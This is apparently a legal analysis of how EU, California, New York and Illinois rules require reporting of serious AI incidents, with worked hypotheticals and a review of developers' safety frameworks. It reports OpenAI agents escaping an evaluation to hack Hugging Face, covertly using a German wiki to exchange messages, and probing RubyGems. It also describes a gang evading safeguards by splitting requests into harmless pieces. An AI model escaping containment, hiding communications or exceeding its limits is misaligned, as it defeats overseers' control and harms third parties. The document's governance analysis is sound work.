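The Code's five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) of the act doesn't list. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the listed harms. Many serious breaches arguably would, for example by exposing patient records and damaging computer systems. The argument would matter more if model weights had been stolen but not yet used. A signatory that didn't report such a theft would still be taking a considerable risk, since it is explicitly listed in the Code.

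### The hospital attack from first suspicion to final report

Suppose the hospitals are in Belgium and the model's provider has signed the Code. The gang attacks them on Monday 1 March 2027. The provider's staff read about the attack in the newspapers, but nobody mentions an AI model, so no reporting deadline has started.

On 9 March, a security firm publishes part of the malicious code, and an employee of the provider thinks its model may have written it. On Thursday 11 March, the provider finds the gang's conversation in its logs. The provider is aware of its model's involvement from that day at the latest. A strict regulator might treat it as aware from 9 March if the employee's suspicion was already well founded.

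The provider has to decide which deadline applies. A hospital network is probably critical infrastructure, because the AI Act takes its definition of the term from a 2022 EU directive on critical entities, which covers health care. The provider can be less sure that the disruption was irreversible. The hospitals accepted ambulances again after two days, but some patients may have missed treatment they needed at the time. If the disruption was irreversible, the initial report is due by Saturday 13 March. If it wasn't, the attack is still a serious cybersecurity breach, and the report is due by Tuesday 16 March. A careful provider would report by the 13th, since it can submit an incomplete report and add the missing information later.

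In the initial report, the provider names the hospitals, the model and the approximate dates, and explains how the code in the gang's conversation matches the published sample. It adds that it has closed the account. It doesn't yet know how the gang got past the safeguards.

On 25 March, the hospitals announce that a patient died in a diverted ambulance. The ten-day limit for reporting deaths also starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so it ended on 21 March, before the provider knew that anyone had died. The Code has no rule for this situation. The provider could wait and include the death in its first intermediate report, due by 10 April, but Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", which is a strong argument for telling the AI Office at once.

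The provider then discovers that the gang had split its requests into harmless-looking pieces. It trains the model to recognise the method and reassesses the cyber risk. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If the provider completes this work on 20 April, its final report is due by 19 June, 100 days after it found the conversation. The provider largely decides when an incident is resolved, but it gains little by delaying because it must send the AI Office a new report every four weeks until then.

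### Commission guidance and complaints about vagueness

The Commission has published a form for these reports but has explained little about which events to report. The form dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and follows the list of information in Commitment 9. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission wanted the form to make reporting consistent and transparent. The form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out.

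Guidance on the definition of a serious incident exists only for high-risk AI systems, whose providers have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), published in September 2025, expressly excludes reports under Article 55. Providers of models can still draw on it because both duties share one definition. According to Taylor Wessing, the draft's criteria for property are how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. For the environment, the draft refers to existing directives that presuppose irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. These criteria suit accidents better than crimes committed with some help from a chatbot.

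DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism that the terms in Article 3(49) are vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how anyone can apply the threshold of seriousness uniformly, given that the whole reporting process depends on it. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, wants reporting to focus on genuinely serious harms and fit with existing laws. Overlap is a problem, since the hospitals in the example would probably also have to report the attack under cybersecurity and data protection law. For misuse, the harder question is how much a model has to contribute to the harm, and worked examples from the AI Office would help more with that than a narrower definition, which wouldn't settle it.

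The vagueness also gives companies considerable discretion. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide what to report, when and how after AI agents break out of their limits, and that governments are demanding change.

### Reports that are publicly known

The AI Office must keep the reports confidential, so the public learns of them only through companies, officials and the press. One well-established report concerns the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which OpenAI's models carried out after escaping from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the hack to both the AI Office and the public.

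OpenAI may have filed a second report, about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over for two months and used to exchange messages, producing about 18,000 posts. In early September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receipt of an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats this as a report on the wiki and adds that Regnier wouldn't give its date. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) relays Regnier's remark without specifying which incident the report concerned, so he may have meant the report about Hugging Face.

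A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploitation. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. The narrow reading is defensible if the agents did no measurable harm, because the definition excludes near misses.

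Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the attack therefore probably falls outside Article 55, and asks the Commission to clarify how providers should report such incidents. Bastians and Herbosch consider the attack reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test.

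The dispute matters little for ordinary misuse, because customers mostly use models that are already on the market. But all three incidents involved agents acting against their developer's wishes. As of early December 2026, no Article 55 report about a person misusing a released model is publicly known.

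## California's critical safety incident, element by element

California requires developers to report far fewer events than the EU does. In Europe, one death that a model indirectly led to can be a serious incident. SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" instead, and most misuse of a released model qualifies only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that Governor Newsom signed, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

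- Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

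Stolen model weights or loss of control count as a critical safety incident once one person is injured. An earlier draft was broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists an amendment, made to meet opponents' concerns, that limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. A developer whose model weights end up with a criminal group therefore has nothing to report under this definition until somebody gets hurt. Lawmakers did make the bill stricter elsewhere, halving the threshold for catastrophic risk, which an earlier California State Assembly analysis put at more than 100 deaths.

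Only deception is reportable before anyone suffers harm, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a clause like California's deception clause determines whether an event that precedes harm is reportable at all. The clause seems written for a model that hides its behaviour on its own initiative, but it isn't explicitly limited to that case. If a user told a model to disguise its answers so that the developer's filters missed them, the developer might have to report that too, provided the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which ordinary fraud wouldn't.

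Misuse can also qualify as a critical safety incident when it involves stolen model weights. Suppose the hospital gang had stolen the weights instead of paying for an account, and one patient died in the attack. The developer would probably have to report the theft, because it resulted in a death. The developer could object that the gang's later decisions caused the death. The European phrase "directly or indirectly" would help to answer that objection, but California's clause doesn't include it.

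SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a wider version of the clause on weights, under which damage to property is enough. This version helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, but it doesn't extend the duty to report.

### What makes a risk catastrophic

Someone who misuses a released model through an ordinary account hasn't stolen any weights, and usually nobody has lost control of the model. The developer will then have to report only if the harm comes from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above one of the two thresholds. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

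- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds are alternatives, so different sorts of harm can't be combined to reach one. An incident with 40 serious injuries and $800 million in damage falls short of both. "Property" includes intangible property, which might cover a hospital's patient data, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. A ransom payment seems to be a loss of property. Income that a hospital loses by cancelling operations is harder to classify, and the act doesn't mention it.

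SB 53 doesn't define "single incident," which matters a great deal for fraud. Theft includes theft by false pretense, so an agent that runs romance scams without supervision is engaged in conduct the law covers. If it takes $20,000 each from 60,000 people over a year, the total is $1.2 billion, but whether the developer has to report depends on whether this is one incident or 60,000. The same doubt would arise if a gang used one tool against 30 hospitals over six weeks.

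Three exclusions narrow the definition further. Under one of them, a risk isn't catastrophic if it comes from model output that is also publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If a textbook already contains what the model told a would-be poisoner, the exclusion probably applies. It is much less likely to apply if the model corrected that person's particular mistakes over several weeks, because a textbook wouldn't contain those corrections. The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that carries out an attack, even if the agent uses published techniques.

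The act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. This exclusion would cover a model that only translated the ransom note. It adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. The remaining exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government.

### Whether the harm has to reach the threshold

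SB 53 covers harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which can be read in two ways. Suppose a man makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model and releases it in a crowded station, where it could have killed hundreds of people but kills four. On a strict reading, the risk was that more than 50 people would die or be seriously injured, so it hasn't materialised. On a broader reading, the risk materialised when he released the agent, and the four deaths resulted from it.

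The strict reading fits the rest of the list better, because the legislature wrote "death or bodily injury" where it wanted a low threshold. The Assembly committee's analysis also supports the strict reading, since it describes catastrophic risks as ones that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The broader reading has support in the act's instruction that courts construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include promptly informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A developer's lawyers would probably defend the strict reading in court, but a sensible developer would still report the four deaths, since the report is short and confidential.

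### Attacks that a person directs

If a worse version of the hospital attack happened in California and 60 patients suffered serious injuries because ambulances had to turn away, the developer would not have to report it, nor would it have to if there were 600 victims. The number of victims would be high enough, but the gang told the model what to write at each step and ran the code itself, so people supervised the cyberattack from beginning to end. The model also had nothing to do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

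A lawyer could argue that the attack counts as a case of evading control, but the argument is weak. It relies on the definition's reference to the control of the "developer or user". The gang tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, so the model might have evaded its developer's control even while obeying a criminal. But in a jailbreak, the person evades the developer's control, and the model follows instructions. If the argument were accepted, the condition about human oversight would also rarely matter, because criminals who want serious help with an attack will often have to get around safeguards.

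The outcome changes with fairly small changes to the facts:

| Event | Critical safety incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gang directs each step of a cyberattack that seriously injures 60 patients | No | People supervised the attack |
| The gang gives an agent a list of hospitals and leaves it to break in and demand ransoms; one attack seriously injures 60 patients | Probably | The agent acted without meaningful supervision |
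| The same agent's attack seriously injures 40 patients and does $800 million in damage | Probably not | The harm is below both thresholds |
| A gang member approves every step the agent proposes without reading it; 60 patients suffer serious injuries | Unclear | The approval may not be "meaningful" oversight |
| A man makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model, and its release seriously injures 60 people | Yes, unless an exclusion applies | Human direction makes no difference for these weapons |
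| Police arrest the man before he releases it | No | The risk hasn't caused harm |

SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful", so it is unclear how much human involvement takes an attack outside the definition. A gang that chooses the victims and collects the money has some control over the attack. But "oversight", "intervention" and "supervision" all suggest that somebody is involved while the model acts, so giving an order at the start probably doesn't qualify. The act also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. Read literally, the definition excludes attacks supervised by the criminal as well as those supervised by the developer.

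The harm to the patients is the same however closely the gang watched the agent. The legislature may have wanted to focus on what is new about AI and leave hacking by people to criminal law. That would be a reasonable aim for a law about machines that act alone, but it means the state learns little about how much released models help human attackers. Developers will also struggle to apply the test, because their logs show what a user typed but not whether the user was at the keyboard while the agent worked.

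Developers often can't see the harm, either. In stress tests of reporting rules, *Designing escalation criteria* identified incidents in which a developer sees its model help with a weapon but can't see what happens afterwards. The paper proposes escalating such cases before harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the harm and the path to it. Under SB 53, a developer in this position may report voluntarily but has no duty to until it discovers a qualifying incident.

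### Deadlines and the contents of a report

A frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers an incident on 1 March, the report is due by 16 March, even if the incident took place in January. The act doesn't specify whether discovery occurs when the developer learns the facts or only when it concludes that they meet the definition. The act also doesn't mention suspicion, which is enough to require a report under the EU's Code of Practice.

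The deadline drops to 24 hours if the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which need not be Cal OES. For example, if a radiological device built with a model's help has injured 60 people, and the developer finds in its logs that the attacker built another, it has 24 hours to tell the police. The act is not entirely clear on whether the developer must also report to Cal OES within 15 days, so reporting to both is the safer course.

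This 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a developer reads a conversation in which a user plans to shoot people at a school the next morning, SB 53 doesn't require it to call anyone, because no catastrophic risk has materialised and nobody has lost control of the model. The developer may well still call the police under its own policies or other laws.

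Cal OES must provide a way to report four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats all four as mandatory in a developer's report. The list doesn't include the user's prompts, the safeguards that failed or what the developer has done since, all of which belong in a full report under the EU's Code. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

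Members of the public can also report incidents, so a security researcher who traces a hospital attack to a model could tell the state before the developer does. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Who gets to read the reports

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies. According to its findings, the California Legislature exempted the reports because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

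From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. So few events meet the definition that the first report may have little to aggregate. If there has been only one incident, an anonymous account of it will either be very vague or point to the company involved.

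California could eventually receive fewer reports directly. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated federal rule satisfies California's reporting section by following it, even if the rule doesn't provide for reports to California. A federal rule that could qualify may be coming. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

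### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, such as the risk that an agent writing the company's code could get around staff oversight. Developers must send these summaries even if there has been no incident. They are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs Cal OES in writing.

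The summaries will rarely cover customers' misuse of a released model, but they can still be relevant to misuse because an employee might use a powerful unreleased model to commit crimes. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose these assessments publicly. The final text makes them confidential, and within Cal OES only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use.

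### What Cal OES has built, and proposals to widen the definition

Cal OES receives both kinds of document through a secure online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The portal's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what developers and the public can submit and links to the act. It gives no examples of critical safety incidents, no guidance on "meaningful" oversight and no count of reports received.

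In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that how California sorts and prioritises incoming information is one of the early choices that will shape the law for years. They add that the state will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Better sorting alone can't ensure that if most incidents don't qualify for a report.

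SB 53 requires a yearly review of definitions, but the California Department of Technology has no duty to examine "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which invited public comments until June 2026, lists the three terms under review: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asks for recommendations on extending the incident definition to a range of loss-of-control incidents. The order also mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI, but it doesn't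 ask for recommendations on extending the definition to misuse.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces proposals, not yet law, to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. If the legislature adopts only the change to the definition that the executive order describes, developers still won't have to report a cyberattack that a person directs, regardless of how many people it hurts.

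## How New York and Illinois changed the California model

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk" almost word for word. All three laws therefore exclude an attack on a hospital by a gang that uses a model but directs every step itself. If California's legislature widens its definition, the other two states' definitions won't change automatically. The main differences are that both new laws give developers 72 hours to report a qualifying event, instead of California's 15 days, and that New York lets the office that receives the reports write further rules.

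### When New York's 72 hours start

New York adopted the 72-hour reporting deadline that California proposed in SB 1047 but dropped from SB 53. Under the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, the period starts when the developer either determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

California left open whether a developer discovers an incident when it learns the facts or when it decides that they meet the definition. New York's second trigger largely settles this. Learning the facts is enough to start the reporting period, so a company can't gain time by delaying its legal review. A developer could argue that the word "or" lets it count from whichever event comes later, but this argument is weak because a determination normally comes after the developer learns the facts, and the second trigger would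 then almost never matter.

The facts have to support a reasonable belief that every part of the definition is met, including the amount of harm. Suppose a man releases a nerve agent that he made with expert-level help from a model. The developer finds his conversation on Monday, when hospitals report 45 serious injuries. If the harm has to exceed the threshold of 50, the developer doesn't have to report anything yet. On Wednesday, news reports put the number at 53, and the 72-hour reporting period begins, even if there is no official count.

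The act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. A contractor who reviews flagged conversations might learn the facts several days before anyone in the legal department, and a careful company would measure the reporting deadline from the contractor's discovery.

New York kept California's short list of contents for the report and its 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

### The new office and its portal

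The reports will go to an office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office's first full-time employee, announced on 21 September, is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. Gilman is the deputy director and will oversee the act's implementation.

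On 10 November 2026 the governor's office announced that DIGIT had opened the RAISE Portal, where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the portal is behind a login and that the announcement doesn't name the companies that have registered. The public should eventually find out, because DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

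To register, a large developer files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, one of whom must be responsible for answering the state's inquiries about the act. Privately held companies must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or who did in the past five years. The developer renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

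California has no such registration requirement. Registration would help New York after an attack mainly by giving officials a person to call, since the statute's list of questions doesn't cover how the company monitors for misuse. A developer that operates without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs. A separate clause, covering unreported incidents and failures to send required documents, sets the fines of up to $1 million mentioned in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

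### Who can read New York's reports

Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, even after the office passes them to another part of government. The office's anonymised yearly reports begin in 2028, a year after California's.

New York's office can share reports within government more freely than California's authorities can. It may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. It may weigh the risks to trade secrets and security but, unlike California's authorities, does not have to.

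The broader wording seems to allow New York to share reports with other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing so through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would mostly benefit states without a frontier AI law, because California and Illinois will receive reports of the same incidents directly.

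### Whether New York's rules could add duties

DIGIT may adopt the rules it needs to implement the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* takes it to include imposing additional reporting or publication requirements. Under the statute's slightly more cautious wording, the office "may consider" such requirements if it determines that they will promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. Examples include requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send frontier AI frameworks to the office.

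The office could therefore probably require a follow-up report that explains which safeguards failed, much like the root cause analysis in the EU's Code of Practice. Whether it could require reports of near misses, or of serious cyberattacks that a person directed, is less clear. A rule can't change the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, and developers would argue that the legislature made it narrow on purpose. But the examples in the rulemaking clause aren't exhaustive, and the power to add requirements would achieve little if it covered only the events that developers already have to report. The office could reasonably argue that it may create a separate category of report.

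A duty to monitor would be much harder to create by rule. An order to screen a certain share of conversations is neither a reporting requirement nor a publication requirement. The general power to implement the act provides little basis for such an order either, because the act contains no monitoring duty to implement. The closest provision requires large developers to describe "in detail" in their frontier AI frameworks how they handle identifying critical safety incidents, while Illinois requires them to describe only how they "approach" it.

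The office could, for example, use the phrase "in detail" to require a company to state which conversations it reviews and how long it keeps its logs. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so these statements would bind it, but it could still state that it reviews very little. The office could also require regular figures, such as the number of accounts closed over requests for help with weapons. The company would then have to keep count, but the rule wouldn't determine how hard it looks for misuse.

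Even this limited power sets New York apart. Widening California's reporting duty requires a vote of the legislature, and the engrossed version of the Illinois bill has no comparable clause. DIGIT will also recommend changes to the act in its yearly reports, and Governor Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI models, according to Spangler.

### What Illinois requires

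In Illinois, the 72 hours start only when the developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The Illinois text also requires the developer's report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. California and New York mention a report's contents only when describing the reporting channel that the state must set up.

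In Illinois, the developer must send the report to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency), and both must review it. The attorney general, the only official who can sue a developer for breaking the act, therefore sees every report from the start. In New York, the attorney general sees a report only if DIGIT forwards it. The Illinois arrangement saves time, but it may also make some companies' lawyers more careful about what they admit in the first report.

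The reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The agency's first yearly summary is due by 1 January 2029, two years after the duty to report begins.

The duty to report incidents applies from 1 January 2027, as do the requirements to publish transparency reports and to file a disclosure statement, which large developers in Illinois renew every year. Only the framework and independent audit requirements take effect in 2028. The section on incident reports does not delay the duty until then, although Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the act can suggest that it does, because it lists the duty in a sentence that opens with the 2028 date. The section also sets no deadline for the agency to open its reporting channel, so a developer with an incident in early January 2027 might have to write to both offices directly.

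### One discovery in three states

Suppose a man releases a nerve agent in a railway station in Denver on Monday 1 March 2027, seriously injuring 60 people. The injuries are in the news all week. At 10:00 on Monday 8 March, an investigator at a frontier AI developer finds the conversations in which the developer's frontier model corrected the man's mistakes step by step. At 16:00 on Wednesday 10 March, the developer's chemists and lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

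Although the attack took place in Colorado, the developer must report it to all three states if its model is available in them. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but it doesn't require the harm to happen there. California's law has no such limit on models, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that its drafters explicitly meant it to reach beyond the state's borders. The Illinois reporting section doesn't mention where the harm occurs.

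The Illinois report is due at 10:00 on Thursday 11 March, 72 hours after the investigator found the conversations. The New York report is due at the same time, because the developer already had enough facts for a reasonable belief when the conversations were found. If the developer counted from its formal conclusion instead, it would file on Saturday 13 March, probably two days late. California's deadline is Tuesday 23 March, or 25 March if "discovery" means reaching the formal conclusion rather than finding the facts.

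If the conversations also show that the man made a second container of the agent and hid it, the developer has until 10:00 on Tuesday 9 March to tell an appropriate authority. The deadline is the same in all three states, and one call to the right police force could satisfy all of them. The developer would be wise to send the ordinary reports as well.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
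| Trigger | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that one has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
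| Recipient of the ordinary report | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Publicity | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Exempt; anonymised yearly report from 2028 | Exempt; anonymised yearly report by 1 January 2029 |
| Duty to report applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

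From January, California's 15-day deadline will matter less to companies that also operate in New York and Illinois. They will have to establish the basic facts within three days anyway, and would gain little by waiting another 12 days to report them to California. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that companies already prepared for California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to plan around the strictest deadline, which is 24 hours for imminent danger.

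### Federal reporting as a substitute

New York and Illinois also copied California's clause that lets a developer follow a designated federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. In all three states, a developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law.

In New York, a developer that uses this option must send DIGIT copies of its federal incident reports at the same time as it sends them to the federal authorities, so the state still receives the reports, whereas California could lose them altogether. Illinois doesn't require copies, but its condition is stricter because the federal rule must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The Illinois clause can replace the whole act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard, and not just the duty to report incidents, as in New York.

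No federal scheme clearly meets these conditions yet. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new models, which is different from reporting harm after release. Latham & Watkins suggest that a fuller federal framework, with audits and incident reporting, could qualify in Illinois. The disclosure process planned by the White House's AI task force might also become a candidate.

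An earlier order, from December 2025, told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring wrote in July that the commission had not yet acted, and doubted whether such a standard would survive in court without clear authority from Congress.

On paper, the closest match to the state laws is a federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its text, which Rep. Trahan's office posted in July, repeats much of the states' definition of catastrophic risk. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. An earlier federal bill allowed 15 days. If Congress passed a law with that deadline, California could accept it as equivalent, but New York and Illinois would have trouble doing so.

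## What developers' own frameworks promise about misuse after release

The state laws let each company decide most of what its framework says, so how closely a large developer has to monitor its users depends a good deal on its own framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces such frameworks back to September 2023 and lists twelve companies that have published them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

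How much a company has committed to depends on the wording of its framework. A company that writes "we will review flagged accounts" has promised to review them, but one that writes "we may review flagged accounts" has not. "As appropriate" leaves the decision to the company's judgment, and "aim to" or "strive to" requires only an attempt. Companies also often use the present tense, as in "we maintain a response team". If the company later disbands the team, it has departed from its framework and left a false statement on its website.

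### Which document counts under the law

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the new framework is its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while the older policy remains voluntary. The new framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyber offence, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company responds to safety incidents. By July 2026, Anthropic was also listing harmful manipulation among the risks it covers, probably because the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess that risk.

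Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its own plain sense, without the thresholds for deaths and damage set in state laws. It leaves legal requirements that go further than the policy to separate documents.

OpenAI has also divided its promises between two documents. It has designated its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and OpenAI still calls it the foundation of that work, including practices that go beyond the law. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. No replacement appears to be public as of early December.

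OpenAI's two documents aren't completely separate. OpenAI states in the Frontier Governance Framework that the two together describe its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. California's attorney general could argue that the appendix has become part of the binding framework. The argument would be much weaker for promises that the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention.

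Google doesn't appear to have published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so its Frontier Safety Framework presumably has to satisfy that law as well. But the framework never uses the term "critical safety incident", and it mentions incidents only briefly, mostly as something Google can detect through monitoring and learn from.

### What the companies commit to

Anthropic's firmest promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy concerns chemical and biological weapons. The company "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons of these types. The protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users can bypass them, and threat intelligence to track jailbreaks. Anthropic may change the details but promises to keep the protections at least as robust.

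The policy sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so it has no comparable promise that would help the hospitals. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include that developers quickly detect and act on violations of their usage policies. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't commit to following the full set on its own.

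Anthropic also "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its safeguards and how well they work. It has to publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when criminals find a new use for an old one. The policy lets the company either keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes. If Anthropic described a system for spotting suspicious accounts in a January report and switched it off in February, it could keep its promise by disclosing this in the next report, which might not appear until July. Anthropic "should" also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

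One of Anthropic's voluntary goals was to write an internal report on how different policies for retaining user data could improve its safeguards. Retention matters because investigators can't read conversations that have been deleted. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed the report, but the announcement doesn't include a new retention period.

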